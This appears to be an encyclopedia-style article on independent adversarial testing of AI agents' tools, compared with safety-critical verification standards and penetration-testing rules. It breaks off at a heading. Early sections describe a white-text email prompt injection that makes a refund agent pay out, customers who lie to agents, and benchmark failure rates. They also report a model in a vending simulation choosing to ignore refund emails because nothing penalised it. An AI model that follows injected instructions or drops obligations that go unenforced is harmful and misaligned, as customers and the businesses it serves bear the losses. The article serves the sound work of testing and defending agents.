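# Independent adversarial testing of the tools and permissions given to AI agents

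## AI agents, their tools, and the problem of testing one's own system

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions through tools, such as sending email, querying a database, moving money or running code. Because it can act, an agent that makes a mistake or is tricked can lose money or expose private records, so the company that builds one usually tries to break it before release. In independent adversarial testing, people outside the builder's control do all or part of that work. The main questions are how separate from the builder the testers must be and what they must test when a harmful step comes from the model's choice rather than a bug in the code.

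### How a model's text becomes an action

A language model produces only text, and software around it turns some of that text into actions. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers building on its Claude models, describes this process as a loop. The developer gives the model a list of tools and the required format of each tool's inputs. To use a tool, the model writes a structured request, known as a tool call, with the tool's name and inputs. The developer's software runs the operation and adds the result to the conversation, and the model then either requests another tool or writes its final answer. Anthropic's own servers run a few tools, such as web search, and the developer's software usually receives the record of those calls only after they have run.

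A shop might use an AI agent to handle refunds. The agent can read customer email, look up orders, issue refunds of up to $200 and send messages. These tools, along with the credentials and permissions that limit what each can do, make up the agent's tool access. The shop pays refunds only when the goods come back or the carrier confirms a loss, and it can enforce that rule at several points.

The easiest place to put the rule is the "system prompt", the instructions that the shop writes and the model receives with every conversation, but the rule then works only as long as the model follows it. *AI security testing*, from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, warns that a control that exists only in a system prompt does not protect against injected instructions. The shop can also put the rule into the software that runs the tool calls, which can compare the amount and the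 order number with the shop's records, or hold the refund until an employee approves it. The system that receives the call can also enforce the rule. For example, a payment provider can refuse any refund above $200 from the agent's account, whatever the model has written. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, an entry in a list of common risks, recommends putting authorisation in these receiving systems and checking every request there. Android Developers' *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities*, Google's guidance for app developers, recommends the same.

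### One bad refund, reached three ways

Suppose a customer bought a coat for $180, received it and kept it. A refund would break the shop's rule, but the payment provider would still pay it because it falls under the $200 limit.

An outsider could get a shop's AI agent to issue a refund by sending an email. The visible text asks about opening hours, but below it, in white text on a white background, a line states that the warehouse has the coat back and that the agent must refund the order today. If the agent follows the line as though it came from the shop, the outsider has carried out a prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the agent reads and so doesn't require a conversation with the agent.

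A dishonest customer can attack an AI agent openly, in conversation, by saying that a coat never arrived and, when refused a refund, claiming that a manager approved it last week. *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (Nakash, Kour and colleagues, 2025), from IBM Research, described this threat of users who manipulate a rule-bound agent for personal gain. *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured it in a simulated shop with 33 tools, where a second language model played the customer and changed tactics after each refusal. In one scenario, the customer wants a new gift card refunded to an outside email address without the approval that the shop's policy requires. The agent failed in 28% to 48% of the attacks, depending on which of six models it used. These failures include improper payments and also cases in which the agent refused the bad request but then failed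 to complete the legitimate one that followed. When the simulated customer first made an honest request in the same conversation, the average failure rate rose from about 39% to 56%.

Hashemi Rad and colleagues also tried checking the calls in software, using fixed rules that compared each proposed action with the shop's policy and database. The average failure rate fell only to 31%. Such rules can miss a violation that shows up only in the conversation. In a banking example from *FraudBench* (Pai and Xian, 2026), a transfer between two accounts with the same owner looks valid unless the caller has already admitted that the money is someone else's payroll. The four agents tested acted safely in 49% to 65% of 107 fraud scenarios. These figures are preliminary, since they come from a company's own preprint and each scenario was run only once. In both studies, language models played the customers,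 so the rates are a poor guide to how often human fraudsters would succeed.

The remaining route needs no attacker. An honest customer writes that a button on the coat is loose and asks for a spare. The agent, which has been told to close cases quickly, refunds the full $180, apologises and marks the case as closed. This is an unrequested action, because nobody asked for the money. Claude Opus 5 took a related shortcut in a simulated vending-machine business run by the testing company Andon Labs. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, the model reasoned in one run that it could save money by ignoring refund emails, since it saw no clear penalty. It paid customers $8.54 over six runs, while a rival model, GPT-5.6 Sol, paid $655 and still won. Although Opus 5 withheld refunds and the shop's agent issued one, both pursued an immediate target at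 the expense of a rule that nothing enforced.

All of these are model-driven misuse, meaning harmful or unauthorised tool use that the model carries out, whether or not an attacker or user asked for it. The tool call is identical each time, with the same order number and amount. A tester who tries a refund of $201 and sees the payment provider refuse it has confirmed that this control works, but has not learned whether the model would wrongly refund the coat. The shop could stop all three versions by making the refund tool require a return scan from the warehouse. But then it could not refund a lost parcel, and if it wanted to refund damaged goods based on a customer's description, the model or an employee would still have to use some judgement.

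### What sets an adversarial test apart

Adversarial testing means trying to make a system do what it should not. It includes penetration testing, which looks for ways past a system's security, and red teaming, in which testers act as an adversary. For the refund agent, a tester would plant the email and play the lying customer. The tester would also give the agent many ordinary complaints, pressure it to close them, and watch which tools it calls to see whether it takes actions nobody requested.

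Testers need to watch an agent's tool calls as well as its replies, because what it says may not match what it does. Cloud Security Alliance's *Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026) gives the example of PyRIT, a Microsoft toolkit that automates attacks on language models. PyRIT can record and score an agent's statement that it will disable a firewall, but it cannot by itself observe whether the agent then called the firewall. A tester who reads only the replies could therefore pass an agent that made an improper payment and then wrote an acceptable reply. Models also vary from one attempt to the next, so OWASP asks testers to report how often an attack works, not a single pass or fail.

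In an audit of documents, the auditor reads policies, design papers and lists of permissions without attacking the system. The auditor may well find a serious fault this way, such as an agent's account that allows refunds of $2,000 when the policy limit is $200. The International Software Testing Qualifications Board, which certifies software testers, makes the same distinction between static testing, which examines a product without executing it, and dynamic testing, which runs it (ISTQB's *CTFL Syllabus v4.0.1* (2024)). An audit of documents cannot show whether white text in an email changes what the model does.

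A capability benchmark tests the agent on the work it is meant to do. *τ-bench* (2024), a well-known benchmark for customer service, supplies an orders database, tools, a written policy and a simulated customer with a request. According to *Lost in Simulation* (2026), the agent succeeds if the database ends in the one correct state and the replies contain the information that the task calls for. A high score is evidence that the agent can serve the customers in the benchmark's tasks, but weak evidence of how it would handle a customer who lies. To examine that, Nakash and colleagues had to build a separate set of tests with manipulative users on top of *τ-bench*. Testing only with attacks would also be inadequate, because an agent that refuses every refund would do very well against attackers but be useless to the shop. Hashemi Rad and colleagues therefore matched each attack with a related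 request that the agent ought to grant.

### What builders miss and what they catch

Internal testers work for the organisation whose system is being tested, and third-party testers come from outside it. ISTQB ranks testers' independence by their distance from the work: people testing their own product have none, their teammates have some, testers elsewhere in the organisation have high independence, and outsiders have very high independence. Independence helps, according to ISTQB, because people with different backgrounds and biases tend to notice different kinds of faults and can challenge assumptions that the developers never thought to question. Its teaching text covers software in general and states this as a principle, without measuring the effect.

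The refund agent illustrates this principle. A developer who thinks of email only as information, and not as a way to give the agent commands, will write test emails that contain only complaints. A developer who sees the $200 limit as the safeguard will test only the limit. In each case the developer overlooks the same problem in testing as in design, and more tests by the same people will not fix this.

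Deadlines make it harder for a team to test its own system well. ISTQB lists time pressure among the causes of human error and observes that independent testers may be blamed for a late release. A team with a launch date has a strong incentive to stop testing once the known attacks fail. But repeated tests become less effective at finding new defects, so a suite may pass every week because its tests are old, even if the agent still has flaws.

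A builder who controls the whole test picks the attacks, sets the pass mark and decides which results customers see. Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of the evaluation group Humane Intelligence, criticised a practice in which "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves", in a keynote described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*. Even a team acting in good faith may find three improper refunds in a hundred attempts, judge the risk acceptable and leave the number out of its report.

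Builders still have advantages in testing their own systems. They may already know, for instance, that the order database updates only overnight, which an outsider might spend days finding out. ISTQB says that independence does not replace familiarity and that developers efficiently find many defects in their own code. Builders can also test far more often. The Cloud Security Alliance suggests running automated attacks whenever a team changes the model, the prompt or the application, whereas an outside firm that visits once a year may be reporting on an agent that has since changed. Outside testers may also work in isolation from the developers or fall out with them, and developers may come to feel that someone else is responsible for quality. For most projects, ISTQB recommends combining several levels of independence.

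The large AI companies, whose systems are under test, describe a similar division of labour through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Its *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) gives the main risk assessments to internal teams, while third parties may confirm the results, apply independent methods and supply missing expertise. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), published by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, puts more weight on outsiders and calls third-party evaluators crucial to trusted adoption of advanced AI. Both documents are statements of policy and do not establish how much outside evaluators add.

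### Independence, competence and access

A third-party tester works outside the developer's organization, but the developer may still be able to influence it. Engineering standards for safety-critical software divide independence from such influence into three parts. Technical independence means that the tester uses people, methods and tools that do not come from the developers, and forms its own view of the problem. Managerial independence means that the tester, rather than the developers' management, decides what to test, how to test it and what to report. Financial independence means that the developer cannot influence the tester by controlling its budget, payment or other business.

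A security firm can be a third party without being independent. For example, the company behind the refund agent might supply the list of attacks, edit the draft report and provide half of the firm's income. An internal team with its own methods and a direct line to the board might have more freedom, although the company still pays its salaries. Financial dependence is the hardest kind to remove. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that the leading AI companies pay into a common fund for assessments, with the Frontier Model Forum providing the first capital. This would make testers less dependent on any one developer, but the industry would still be paying for its own assessment.

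Testers need to be competent as well as independent. OWASP says that teams testing agents need expertise in both machine learning and attacking computer systems. An accountant with no ties to the shop who worked through a list of trick prompts from the internet would be independent but would probably miss the white text.

Testers also need access, which is separate from skill and independence. The same guidance tells them to use the model version, prompts, tools, permissions and configuration that the live system uses. A skilled and independent tester who gets only a chat window can pose as a dishonest customer, but cannot place an email in the agent's inbox, send a forged call straight to the refund tool or read the log of calls. Full knowledge is not always the right setting, though, because a shop has reason to worry about ordinary shoppers as well as former employees who know how its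 agent works. The attacking system that Nakash and colleagues built resembles a former employee, since it plans its persuasion around the agent's policy. The simulated customers of Hashemi Rad and colleagues are closer to ordinary shoppers, since they see neither the policy nor the tools.

Access can also work against independence, because the builder can withdraw the credentials, test environment and staff time that the tester depends on.

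## How safety-critical software standards define independence

Software faults in spacecraft, aircraft and industrial plants can kill people, so engineers in those fields had to decide decades ago how far to separate testers from developers. NASA and many others draw on IEEE 1012, a verification and validation standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. Verification checks that software meets its written requirements, and validation checks that it does the job its users need. When people who are separate from the developers do this work, it is called independent verification and validation, or IV&V.

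### What each kind of independence requires

*Verification and Validation Without Independence* (Arthur and Nance, 2000) quotes the 1998 edition of IEEE 1012 on technical independence. The standard excludes anyone who worked on the software from verifying and validating it, because people close to a design tend to overlook its subtler errors.

A second set of tools is sometimes impractical, as with a compiler or a large simulator. In such cases, *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, a National Academies Press chapter by a committee that reviewed NASA's Space Shuttle software in 1993, allows both teams to share one tool. The testers should run extra checks on it, so that a fault in the tool cannot hide a fault in the software. A shared tool could also hide a fault in the shop's refund agent. If the developers' test inbox strips hidden text before the agent reads an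 email, an outside tester who borrows that inbox will never see the white-text attack work.

The 2004 edition of the standard (IEEE, 2005) defines managerial independence as giving responsibility for IV&V to an organisation separate from both the developers and the programme managers. That organisation sets its own schedule and sends its findings to both groups at the same time, without needing the developers' approval first.

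Financial independence requires a separate organisation to control the testers' budget, since a developer behind schedule could otherwise spend the money on finishing the product. A shop might let an outside firm choose its own attacks on the refund agent but pay it by the week and stop paying as the launch approaches. The firm would then have managerial but not financial independence.

### Five ways to organise the work

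An annex to the 2004 edition describes five common forms of IV&V and grades how strictly each meets the three requirements. The annex is informative, so a project can conform to the standard without adopting any of the five forms.

| Form | Who does the work | Technical | Managerial | Financial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | An organisation separate from the developer | Rigorous | Rigorous | Rigorous |
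| Modified | A separate organisation that reports to the main contractor | Rigorous | Conditional | Rigorous |
| Integrated | A separate organisation that works side by side with the developers | Conditional | Rigorous | Rigorous |
| Internal | The developer's own staff, preferably people who did not build the software | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
| Embedded | The developer's own staff, who work beside the development team and check that it follows procedures | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |

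Regulations and standards generally require the classical form of independence where a failure could cause death, the loss of a mission or serious social or financial harm. The US Navy used it for the Trident submarine programme, with one naval laboratory writing the software and another checking it. Even in this form, the two sides work closely together so that the developers can act on the findings quickly.

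In the modified form, a large customer hires one main contractor to manage the whole system, and that contractor hires the testers. IEEE still grades the financial independence of this form as rigorous, because the contractor sets aside a separate budget for IV&V. The 1993 committee, however, pointed out that the testers' money and instructions come from the same office that directs the developers, and that separate contracts preserve only some of the testers' independence. The committee has the better argument, since a separate budget offers little protection if the main contractor can cut it.

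In 2004, IEEE added the integrated form of independence, in which the testers keep their own managers and budget but sit in on the developers' reviews and comment on unfinished work. This makes feedback faster, but the testers may adopt the developers' view of the problem.

Internal IV&V has that risk too, and the testers' colleagues may also press them to be lenient. Because the development group controls the testers' budget, even a "conditional" grade for financial independence seems high. The advantage is that the staff already know the system.

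The embedded form is the weakest of the five. Its staff mainly check that the developers follow their own procedures, and are not required to reassess the design or run independent tests. The name is easily confused with embedded assessment at AI companies, in which an outside evaluator works within the company with access like an employee's. Such an evaluator would be closer to IEEE's integrated form if the company controlled neither the evaluator's budget nor the choice of tests. The committee found similar confusion over the term in 1993, when NASA used "embedded" for almost the whole process of developing Shuttle software.

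### The 2024 edition

IEEE (2025) replaced the 2016 edition with IEEE 1012-2024, which was approved by its board in November 2024 and published in August 2025. The standard had already expanded to cover whole systems and hardware as well as software. The new edition keeps four integrity levels, which set the minimum checks according to how serious a failure would be. It also reorganises the processes it covers. The published scope no longer lists software implementation, support and reuse as separate groups, and its headings now include technical management.

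The new edition's keywords include independent V&V, artificial intelligence, machine learning and Agile development, a way of building software in short cycles. The keywords do not show how an engineer should check a model that chooses its own actions. The public summary does not discuss the five forms, so the 2004 grades may not match the current text. IEEE SA (2026), the institute's standards association, approved a project to revise the standard again in March 2026. On the same day, it approved work on a separate standard for evaluating generative and agentic AI in business applications.

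### The argument over distance on the Space Shuttle

NASA set up its independent verification and validation programme after the loss of the Space Shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Two years later, the National Research Council learned that the company that had written the Shuttle's software had also verified and validated it. The council recommended giving this work to bodies outside both the Shuttle programme and the NASA centres that developed and operated the Shuttle, according to a 2014 audit by NASA's Office of Inspector General, *NASA's Independent Verification and Validation Program*.

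By 1993, NASA was using several forms of independent verification and validation (IV&V) for the Space Shuttle's software. IBM, one of the developers, had an internal IV&V team that reported to a different part of the company from the programmers. Two outside contractors, Intermetrics and Smith Advanced Technology, reported to NASA at the same level as the developers. Intermetrics concentrated on the software for ascent and descent and examined other parts only when the Shuttle programme said they were urgent, which gave the programme some influence over what its testers examined.

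The National Academies Press chapter describes the safety office at NASA's Johnson Space Center as managerially but not financially independent. The office reported to the centre's director, outside the Shuttle programme, but the programme supplied part of the money for its IV&V work. The Air Force and Navy sometimes went further and had their IV&V contractors report to a group entirely outside the programme under test.

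Air Force representatives told the committee that IV&V had found errors that everyone else would have missed, and that a capable outside team gave developers a reason to be careful. But they had also found that the farther a team was from the daily work, the longer its findings took to reach the developers. The committee thought the greatest value of the process came from the exchanges between testers and developers. This counts against the common view that independent testers should stay away until the product is finished and then deliver a verdict.

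Arthur and Nance gave more weight to the danger of being too close to the developers. A company's quality-assurance staff and its developers ultimately answer to the same senior manager, who also has to deliver on time and within budget. When quality and the deadline conflict, they argued, the internal staff have little power to insist on quality, whereas an IV&V team owes its loyalty to the customer.

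They also disputed the complaint that IV&V costs too much. They cited one estimate that it adds 10% to 18% to development costs, but also a 1981 study by Radatz, which estimated that IV&V saved 92% to 180% of its own cost when it began at the requirements stage and only 20% to 28% when it began with coding. The study compared projects that had IV&V with projects that had none, so it cannot separate the benefit of independence from the benefit of extra checking. An experiment that Arthur and colleagues reported in 1999 comes closer to isolating independence, because both of its development efforts had verification and validation but only one had an independent team. That team found errors a stage earlier, and removing them took half the effort. Because the experiment covered only two efforts, a difference in the teams' skill could explain part of the result.

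### NASA's programme today

*SWE-141*, part of NASA's software engineering rules, requires independent verification and validation (IV&V) for human spaceflight, for projects that cost more than $1 billion and for some cheaper projects with important payloads. The IV&V provider cannot belong to a company associated with the developer and must have no real or apparent conflict of interest. NASA's IV&V facility in West Virginia does the work unless the agency approves another provider.

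A senior official can also select projects that do not qualify automatically. Under earlier versions of the rule, this was NASA's chief of safety and mission assurance. It is now the head of a mission directorate, one of the divisions that run NASA's missions. An official responsible for a mission's progress may be less willing to add a check that could delay it. The effect is limited because the official can only add projects to those the rule already covers.

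The director of NASA's IV&V programme reports to the chief of safety and mission assurance, according to the agency's *IV&V Organization*, so the reporting line bypasses the project managers. Goddard Space Flight Center, which also develops spacecraft, provides the programme's administrative support.

NASA's independent verification and validation (IV&V) programme has its own budget, so a project manager who is short of funds cannot spend it, but the budget has not covered all the work. In fiscal 2014, NASA identified 17 projects for IV&V and could pay for 13. The other four had to accept the risk or reduce it another way. The NASA Office of Inspector General found that the agency did not properly manage the risks of projects that qualified for IV&V and went without. It also found that NASA had spent $12.3 million of the programme's $37.5 million in the previous year on facilities and running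 costs. In 2010, the programme paid $993,000 to replace the roof of a building that NASA did not own.

If the programme lacks the money to cover a project, the project must now either pay for IV&V itself or obtain a formal waiver. Paying keeps the check in place but gives the project some financial power over its testers. The programme's own funding also depends on political decisions. The Dominion Post, a West Virginia newspaper, reported that the president's budget request for fiscal 2026 would have cut one of the programme's accounts from $39.2 million to $9.9 million, and that two of the state's members of Congress were trying to preserve the money.

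The IV&V team chooses what to examine by assessing where in the system a fault is most likely and would do the most damage, and it revises this assessment as the project changes. NASA says that the team determines its own scope and methods, but the same guidance also has the team negotiate its plan with the project. Some negotiation is unavoidable because testers need documents and access to the system, but it threatens managerial independence if the project can use it to keep part of the software out of the plan.

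NASA's *IVV 09-1* (2023), the technical framework for its independent verification and validation programme, directs analysts to ask whether the software will do what it should, avoid doing what it should not, and respond as expected under adverse conditions. A team that tested only the features listed in a specification would answer the first question but could miss the other two.

### Independence that rises with risk

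NASA reserves full independent verification and validation for its most important projects. Standards for aircraft, industrial equipment and cars set several grades of independence, which become stricter as the possible harm grows.

DO-178C, which the standards body RTCA published in 2011, is the main standard for aircraft software. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts it as a way to show compliance with FAA rules. The standard assigns software to one of five levels according to the worst effect a failure could have on the aircraft. Each level has a list of objectives, some of which the developer must meet "with independence".

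| Software level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives that need independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 |

Levels A and B have almost the same number of objectives and differ mainly in how many a second person must check. But DO-178C requires less separation than IEEE's classical form of independence. Verification is independent if someone other than the item's author does it, and a colleague on the same team can qualify. In some cases a tool can do the check. Levels C and D require independence only for quality assurance, where the staff must also have the authority to make sure that developers correct problems.

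IEC 61508, a general standard for safety systems such as the emergency shutdown of a chemical plant, defines independence by organisational distance. It has four safety integrity levels, with higher levels requiring the safety function to work more reliably. At level 1, an independent person can assess whether the system is safe enough. Level 2 requires an independent person or department, level 3 an independent department or organisation, and level 4 an independent organisation. At levels 2 and 3, the stricter option becomes more appropriate when the design or technology is new, the system is complex or the developer lacks experience with similar designs. Most AI agents would meet at least one of these conditions.

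ISO 26262, the equivalent for road vehicles, has four grades of independence. Under I0, the check is recommended, and someone other than the author does it. I1 requires the check and requires that someone other than the author do it. I2 requires someone from another team with a different direct superior, and I3 requires someone whose department or organisation is independent in its management, resources and authority to release the product. For the overall safety assessment, the grade rises from I0 to I3 as the hazard becomes more serious.

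ISO 26262 makes an exception for the review of the original hazard analysis, which requires I3 whatever the risk. This is sensible because the hazard analysis determines how strict all the later checks will be, and a team that underestimated the danger would otherwise also reduce the scrutiny of its own estimate. A shop could make this mistake by classing its refund agent as low risk because each payment is under $200, forgetting that the agent can issue thousands of them.

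### Boeing's own staff and the 737 MAX

US aviation law allows the FAA to delegate parts of certification to a manufacturer's employees, who check on the agency's behalf that a design meets the rules. Boeing had a large unit of such employees when it developed the 737 MAX. They owed a duty to the FAA, but Boeing paid and managed them, so their independence was close to IEEE's internal form.

The Boeing 737 MAX had a new flight-control function called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots and relied on a single sensor at a time. Two of the aircraft crashed after false sensor readings activated MCAS, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019. The crashes killed 346 people.

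In its September 2020 report on the certification, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure cited an internal Boeing survey from 2016. Of the responding employees with delegated authority, 39% perceived potential undue pressure, and about 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of aviation regulators from several countries, had also examined the certification and found signs of undue pressure in 2019.

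The inquiries also found problems with how information reached the FAA. During a simulator test in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged the result catastrophic. According to the House committee, four Boeing employees with delegated authority knew of this and did not tell the FAA. Boeing later made MCAS more powerful and extended it to lower speeds. The international panel found that information about the system had reached the FAA in fragments, through groups that were not in contact with one another, so its staff struggled to see the effect of the changes.

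Independent staff could not make up for this missing information. The FAA group that set pilot training requirements consisted of agency employees, whom Boeing did not pay. In a 2021 settlement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived that group about MCAS. Prosecutors charged only one of the two, and a jury later acquitted him. Moving every delegated task to the FAA would have reduced the pressure on the people doing the checks, but would not by itself have given them the simulator result.

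Congress addressed both problems in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The FAA now approves each member of a manufacturer's unit, and supervisors who interfere with their work face civil penalties. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including details of any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the crew. The act kept delegation, partly because manufacturers employ many of the necessary experts.

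The act did not remove the financial tie. An expert panel it required reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised its unit and left fewer opportunities for interference. The panel still saw room for retaliation through decisions about pay and furloughs.

### Where agents break the assumptions

A shop can use these standards to organise the people who test its refund agent. The standards are less useful for deciding what those people should do, because they are written for software whose requirements the developer can write down. IEEE expects verification to show that requirements are complete, consistent and testable. The rule that the payment provider must refuse any refund above $200 easily meets these criteria. A rule that the agent should refund damaged goods when the customer's description is credible does not, because two careful testers could disagree about the same email.

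The list of forbidden actions is even harder to complete. An agent that can read orders and send messages could give one customer's address to another, or promise a discount that the shop does not offer. NASA's question about what software should not do is the right one here, but its analysts can trace unwanted behaviour through requirements, design and code. The shop's developers cannot trace the model's decision to refund a coat with a loose button in the same way, because they wrote no code for that decision.

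Traditional coverage measures have the same problem. At the highest level of DO-178C, someone other than the developer must verify that the tests have shown how each condition in the code's decisions affects the decision's outcome. This works because a programmer wrote those decisions as separate branches. Testers can measure coverage of the software around a language model this way, but the model's choice between refunding a coat and sending a button comes from calculations across a very large number of learned values, with no branch for either option.

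The standards also assume that software behaves repeatably. When conventional software passes a test, engineers usually expect it to keep passing until someone changes the software or its environment. With an agent, the developer may report no failures in 20 attempts while an outside tester reports one, even if both tested honestly and correctly. IEEE's managerial independence would therefore have to cover how many times the tester repeats an attack and what failure rate they report.

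A shop also usually buys its model from another company and cannot inspect how that company built it. IEEE's advice on reused software with missing original records offers a partial answer. Testers can run the software on a wide range of inputs and compare the results with what they would expect from its manual. Engineers can also add limit checks to the surrounding software so that it rejects bad output, much as the payment provider rejects large refunds. IEEE warns that such tests can miss faults that do not show in the output, and that limit checks are hard to extend to every situation.

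The advice on separate tools also becomes more demanding. Many testers use one language model to invent attacks on an agent and another to judge whether the attacks succeeded. If the agent's own model does both jobs, an outside firm with its own staff, budget and plan may still share the developer's blind spots, because a model that misses a hidden instruction in an email may miss it again when grading the test. The 1993 committee's rule for a shared compiler would apply here, so testers should check the grading model against human-judged cases before they rely on its results.

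## Who may carry out a penetration test under government, payment card and EU banking rules

Standards for safety-critical software cover checking in general, but rules on penetration testing deal more directly with whether the people who attack a system may work for the organisation that owns it. US federal agencies, businesses that handle payment cards and EU financial firms follow different rules. All three sets allow an internal team to run at least some tests, on conditions that range from a separate reporting line to a supervisor's approval. The rules cover computer systems in general, unlike AIUC-1, a certificate designed for AI agents, so applying them to the refund agent takes some inference.

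### Impartial testers for US federal systems

*Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, better known as SP 800-53, is a catalogue of safeguards, or controls, for US federal systems from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Control CA-2 covers assessments of whether the other controls work, and CA-8 covers penetration testing. CA-2(1) and CA-8(1) are enhancements, which make a control stricter, and they require independent people to do this work.

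NIST treats independence as impartiality. Under CA-2(1), assessors must have no actual or perceived conflict of interest in developing, operating or managing the system, or in judging whether its controls work. They must not assess their own work, act as managers or employees of the organisation they serve, or become advocates for whoever hired them. CA-8(1) sets a similar standard for penetration testers and refers to CA-2(1) for the details.

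NIST also lets an agency obtain an independent assessment from another part of its own organisation. This seems to conflict with the ban on assessors acting as employees, since internal testers are employees. The most natural reading is that the ban refers to the part of the organisation under assessment, so one bureau's security team could test another bureau's system, but NIST does not say so explicitly.

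Under NIST's approach, an authorising official decides how independent a system's assessor must be, based on the harm a failure could do, and whether a particular assessor is independent enough. This official is a senior federal employee who formally accepts the risk of running the system. IEC 61508 instead sets a minimum organisational distance for each safety level. NIST's approach is more flexible, but the authorising official may also be responsible for the work that the system supports, and so may want the system running soon.

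With an outside firm, the official also has to consider the contract. NIST considers a hired assessor independent enough if, for example, the system's owner takes no direct part in the contracting or cannot influence the assessor's impartiality. A manager who runs the refund agent, picks the testing firm and decides whether to renew its contract would not meet the first condition, so the firm would need some other protection from that manager's influence. Under IEEE 1012, this problem would fall under managerial and financial independence.

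If a small organisation has nobody outside the system owner's chain of command who can do an assessment, NIST accepts one by people inside that chain, provided independent experts carefully review the results. This works better for a document audit than for a penetration test. A reviewer could notice that the testers of the refund agent sent no emails with hidden text, but could not learn from the results whether such an email would have worked.

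CA-8 leaves the agency to decide which systems need penetration tests and how often. The testers need proven skills, and everyone agrees on the rules of engagement beforehand. The standard method starts by analyzing the system with full knowledge of it, which for the refund agent would presumably include its prompt and its list of tools. Another enhancement, CA-8(2), adds red-team exercises with social engineering, in which testers deceive people by email, telephone or conversation. NIST had human targets in mind, but it seems reasonable to extend the exercises to a model that reads email and talks to customers. Testers would then try both the planted email and the lying customer.

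Suppose a federal agency ran the shop and had built the refund agent itself. A red team in another department could qualify under CA-8(1) if its members had not helped build or run the agent and did not report to the people who did. The authorising official would still have to agree. If one executive directed both departments and had promised a launch date, the official could reasonably see a conflict of interest.

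### FedRAMP's outside assessors

The rules on who may test the refund agent change if a company sells it to federal agencies as a cloud service. The company may then need approval from the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which sets common security requirements so that each agency does not have to repeat the whole assessment.

FedRAMP launched new rules on 24 June 2026. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), explains that services now receive a "certification" in one of four classes. Classes B, C and D replace the old Low, Moderate and High levels, and Class A is a transitional step for providers that plan to move to a higher class. According to FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026), services in Classes B to D need an independent assessment at least once a year, but it is optional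 for Class A. Providers can already use the new rules, and those with existing certifications must follow them from January 2027.

The company's own red team cannot do this assessment, whichever department it belongs to. FedRAMP's recognition rules for assessors (FedRAMP, 2026) require the programme to reject attestations from any assessor it has not formally recognised. FedRAMP can assess a service itself, but it describes this as extremely rare. Under an earlier FedRAMP rule, an agency could choose its own independent assessor and vouch for that assessor's impartiality.

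Recognition has two stages, according to a preview of FedRAMP's guidance. The firm first joins a programme run by the American Association for Laboratory Accreditation (A2LA), a non-profit that checks the competence of laboratories and inspection bodies. A2LA requires firms to spend at least a year in the programme. If A2LA then recommends the firm, FedRAMP decides whether to recognise it. FedRAMP publishes a list of the firms it recognises.

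To keep that status, an assessor must undergo a yearly review by A2LA and a full reassessment every two years, and must complete at least two FedRAMP assessments in each two-year period. An assessor loses recognition at once if its accreditation lapses, and FedRAMP cannot restore it after a second revocation. These rules deal with competence as much as independence. FedRAMP's *3PAO Obligations and Performance Guide*, training material that predates the 2026 rules, required at least three people on every assessment, including a penetration tester.

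An assessor must also wait two years after advising on a service before assessing it, unless FedRAMP publishes an exception for a pilot or other limited process. The older training material told assessors not to assess a system they had consulted on, and mentioned no period after which they could. Two years may be too short, because a firm that designed the refund agent's approval step in January 2025 could assess the agent in February 2027, when its design might still be in use. NIST's ban on assessing one's own work has no time limit, so an authorising official could cite it to object.

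FedRAMP assessors are less independent financially. FedRAMP guidance archived in 2012 left the choice of assessor entirely to the cloud provider, which also had to pay. The 2026 rules on recognition forbid assessors to let a provider's demands influence their work, and FedRAMP can order corrective action or revoke recognition. An assessor that gives in to one client therefore risks losing all its FedRAMP business. But it also depends on providers to hire it, and a firm known for harsh findings may attract fewer clients.

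FedRAMP used to call these firms "third-party assessment organizations" and now calls them "independent assessment services". FedRAMP's *Updating to 2026 Rules* traces the old name to a 2011 memorandum that relied on third parties to assess cloud services. The new name comes from a later law that gave that job to FedRAMP and allowed it to use an "independent assessment service" to check the provider's material. The requirements for recognition barely changed with the name.

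### Types of inspection body

A2LA accredits these assessors under ISO/IEC 17020, an international standard for organisations that inspect products, services or systems. Its 2012 edition divides inspection bodies into three types:

- Type A is an independent third party with no stake in designing, making, supplying, owning or using the things it inspects.
- Type B is a separate and identifiable part of an organisation that does have such a stake, and inspects only for that organisation.
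- Type C also belongs to an organisation with such a stake, but need not be a separate part of it and can inspect for outside customers.

FedRAMP's *3PAO Obligations and Performance Standards*, an older document, allows only Type A and Type C assessors and requires them to be independent of any provider they assess. A red team in another department of the company that developed the refund agent would most resemble Type B, so it would not qualify. The team could take outside clients and try to qualify as Type C, but it still could not assess its own employer's agent.

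The new edition of ISO/IEC 17020 has only two types of inspection body, "Type A" and "Type non-A", according to European Accreditation's *Publication of the new international standards*. *ISO/IEC 17020 Transition*, from the UK's national accreditation body, UKAS, gives the publication date as 27 March 2026, with three years for inspection bodies to move to the new edition. A2LA already lists both editions among its requirements for FedRAMP assessors. Since "non-A" appears to combine Types B and C, FedRAMP cannot keep its old rule just by changing the labels. It could accept only Type A, or rely on the separate requirement that assessors be independent of the provider.

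### How the findings reach the government

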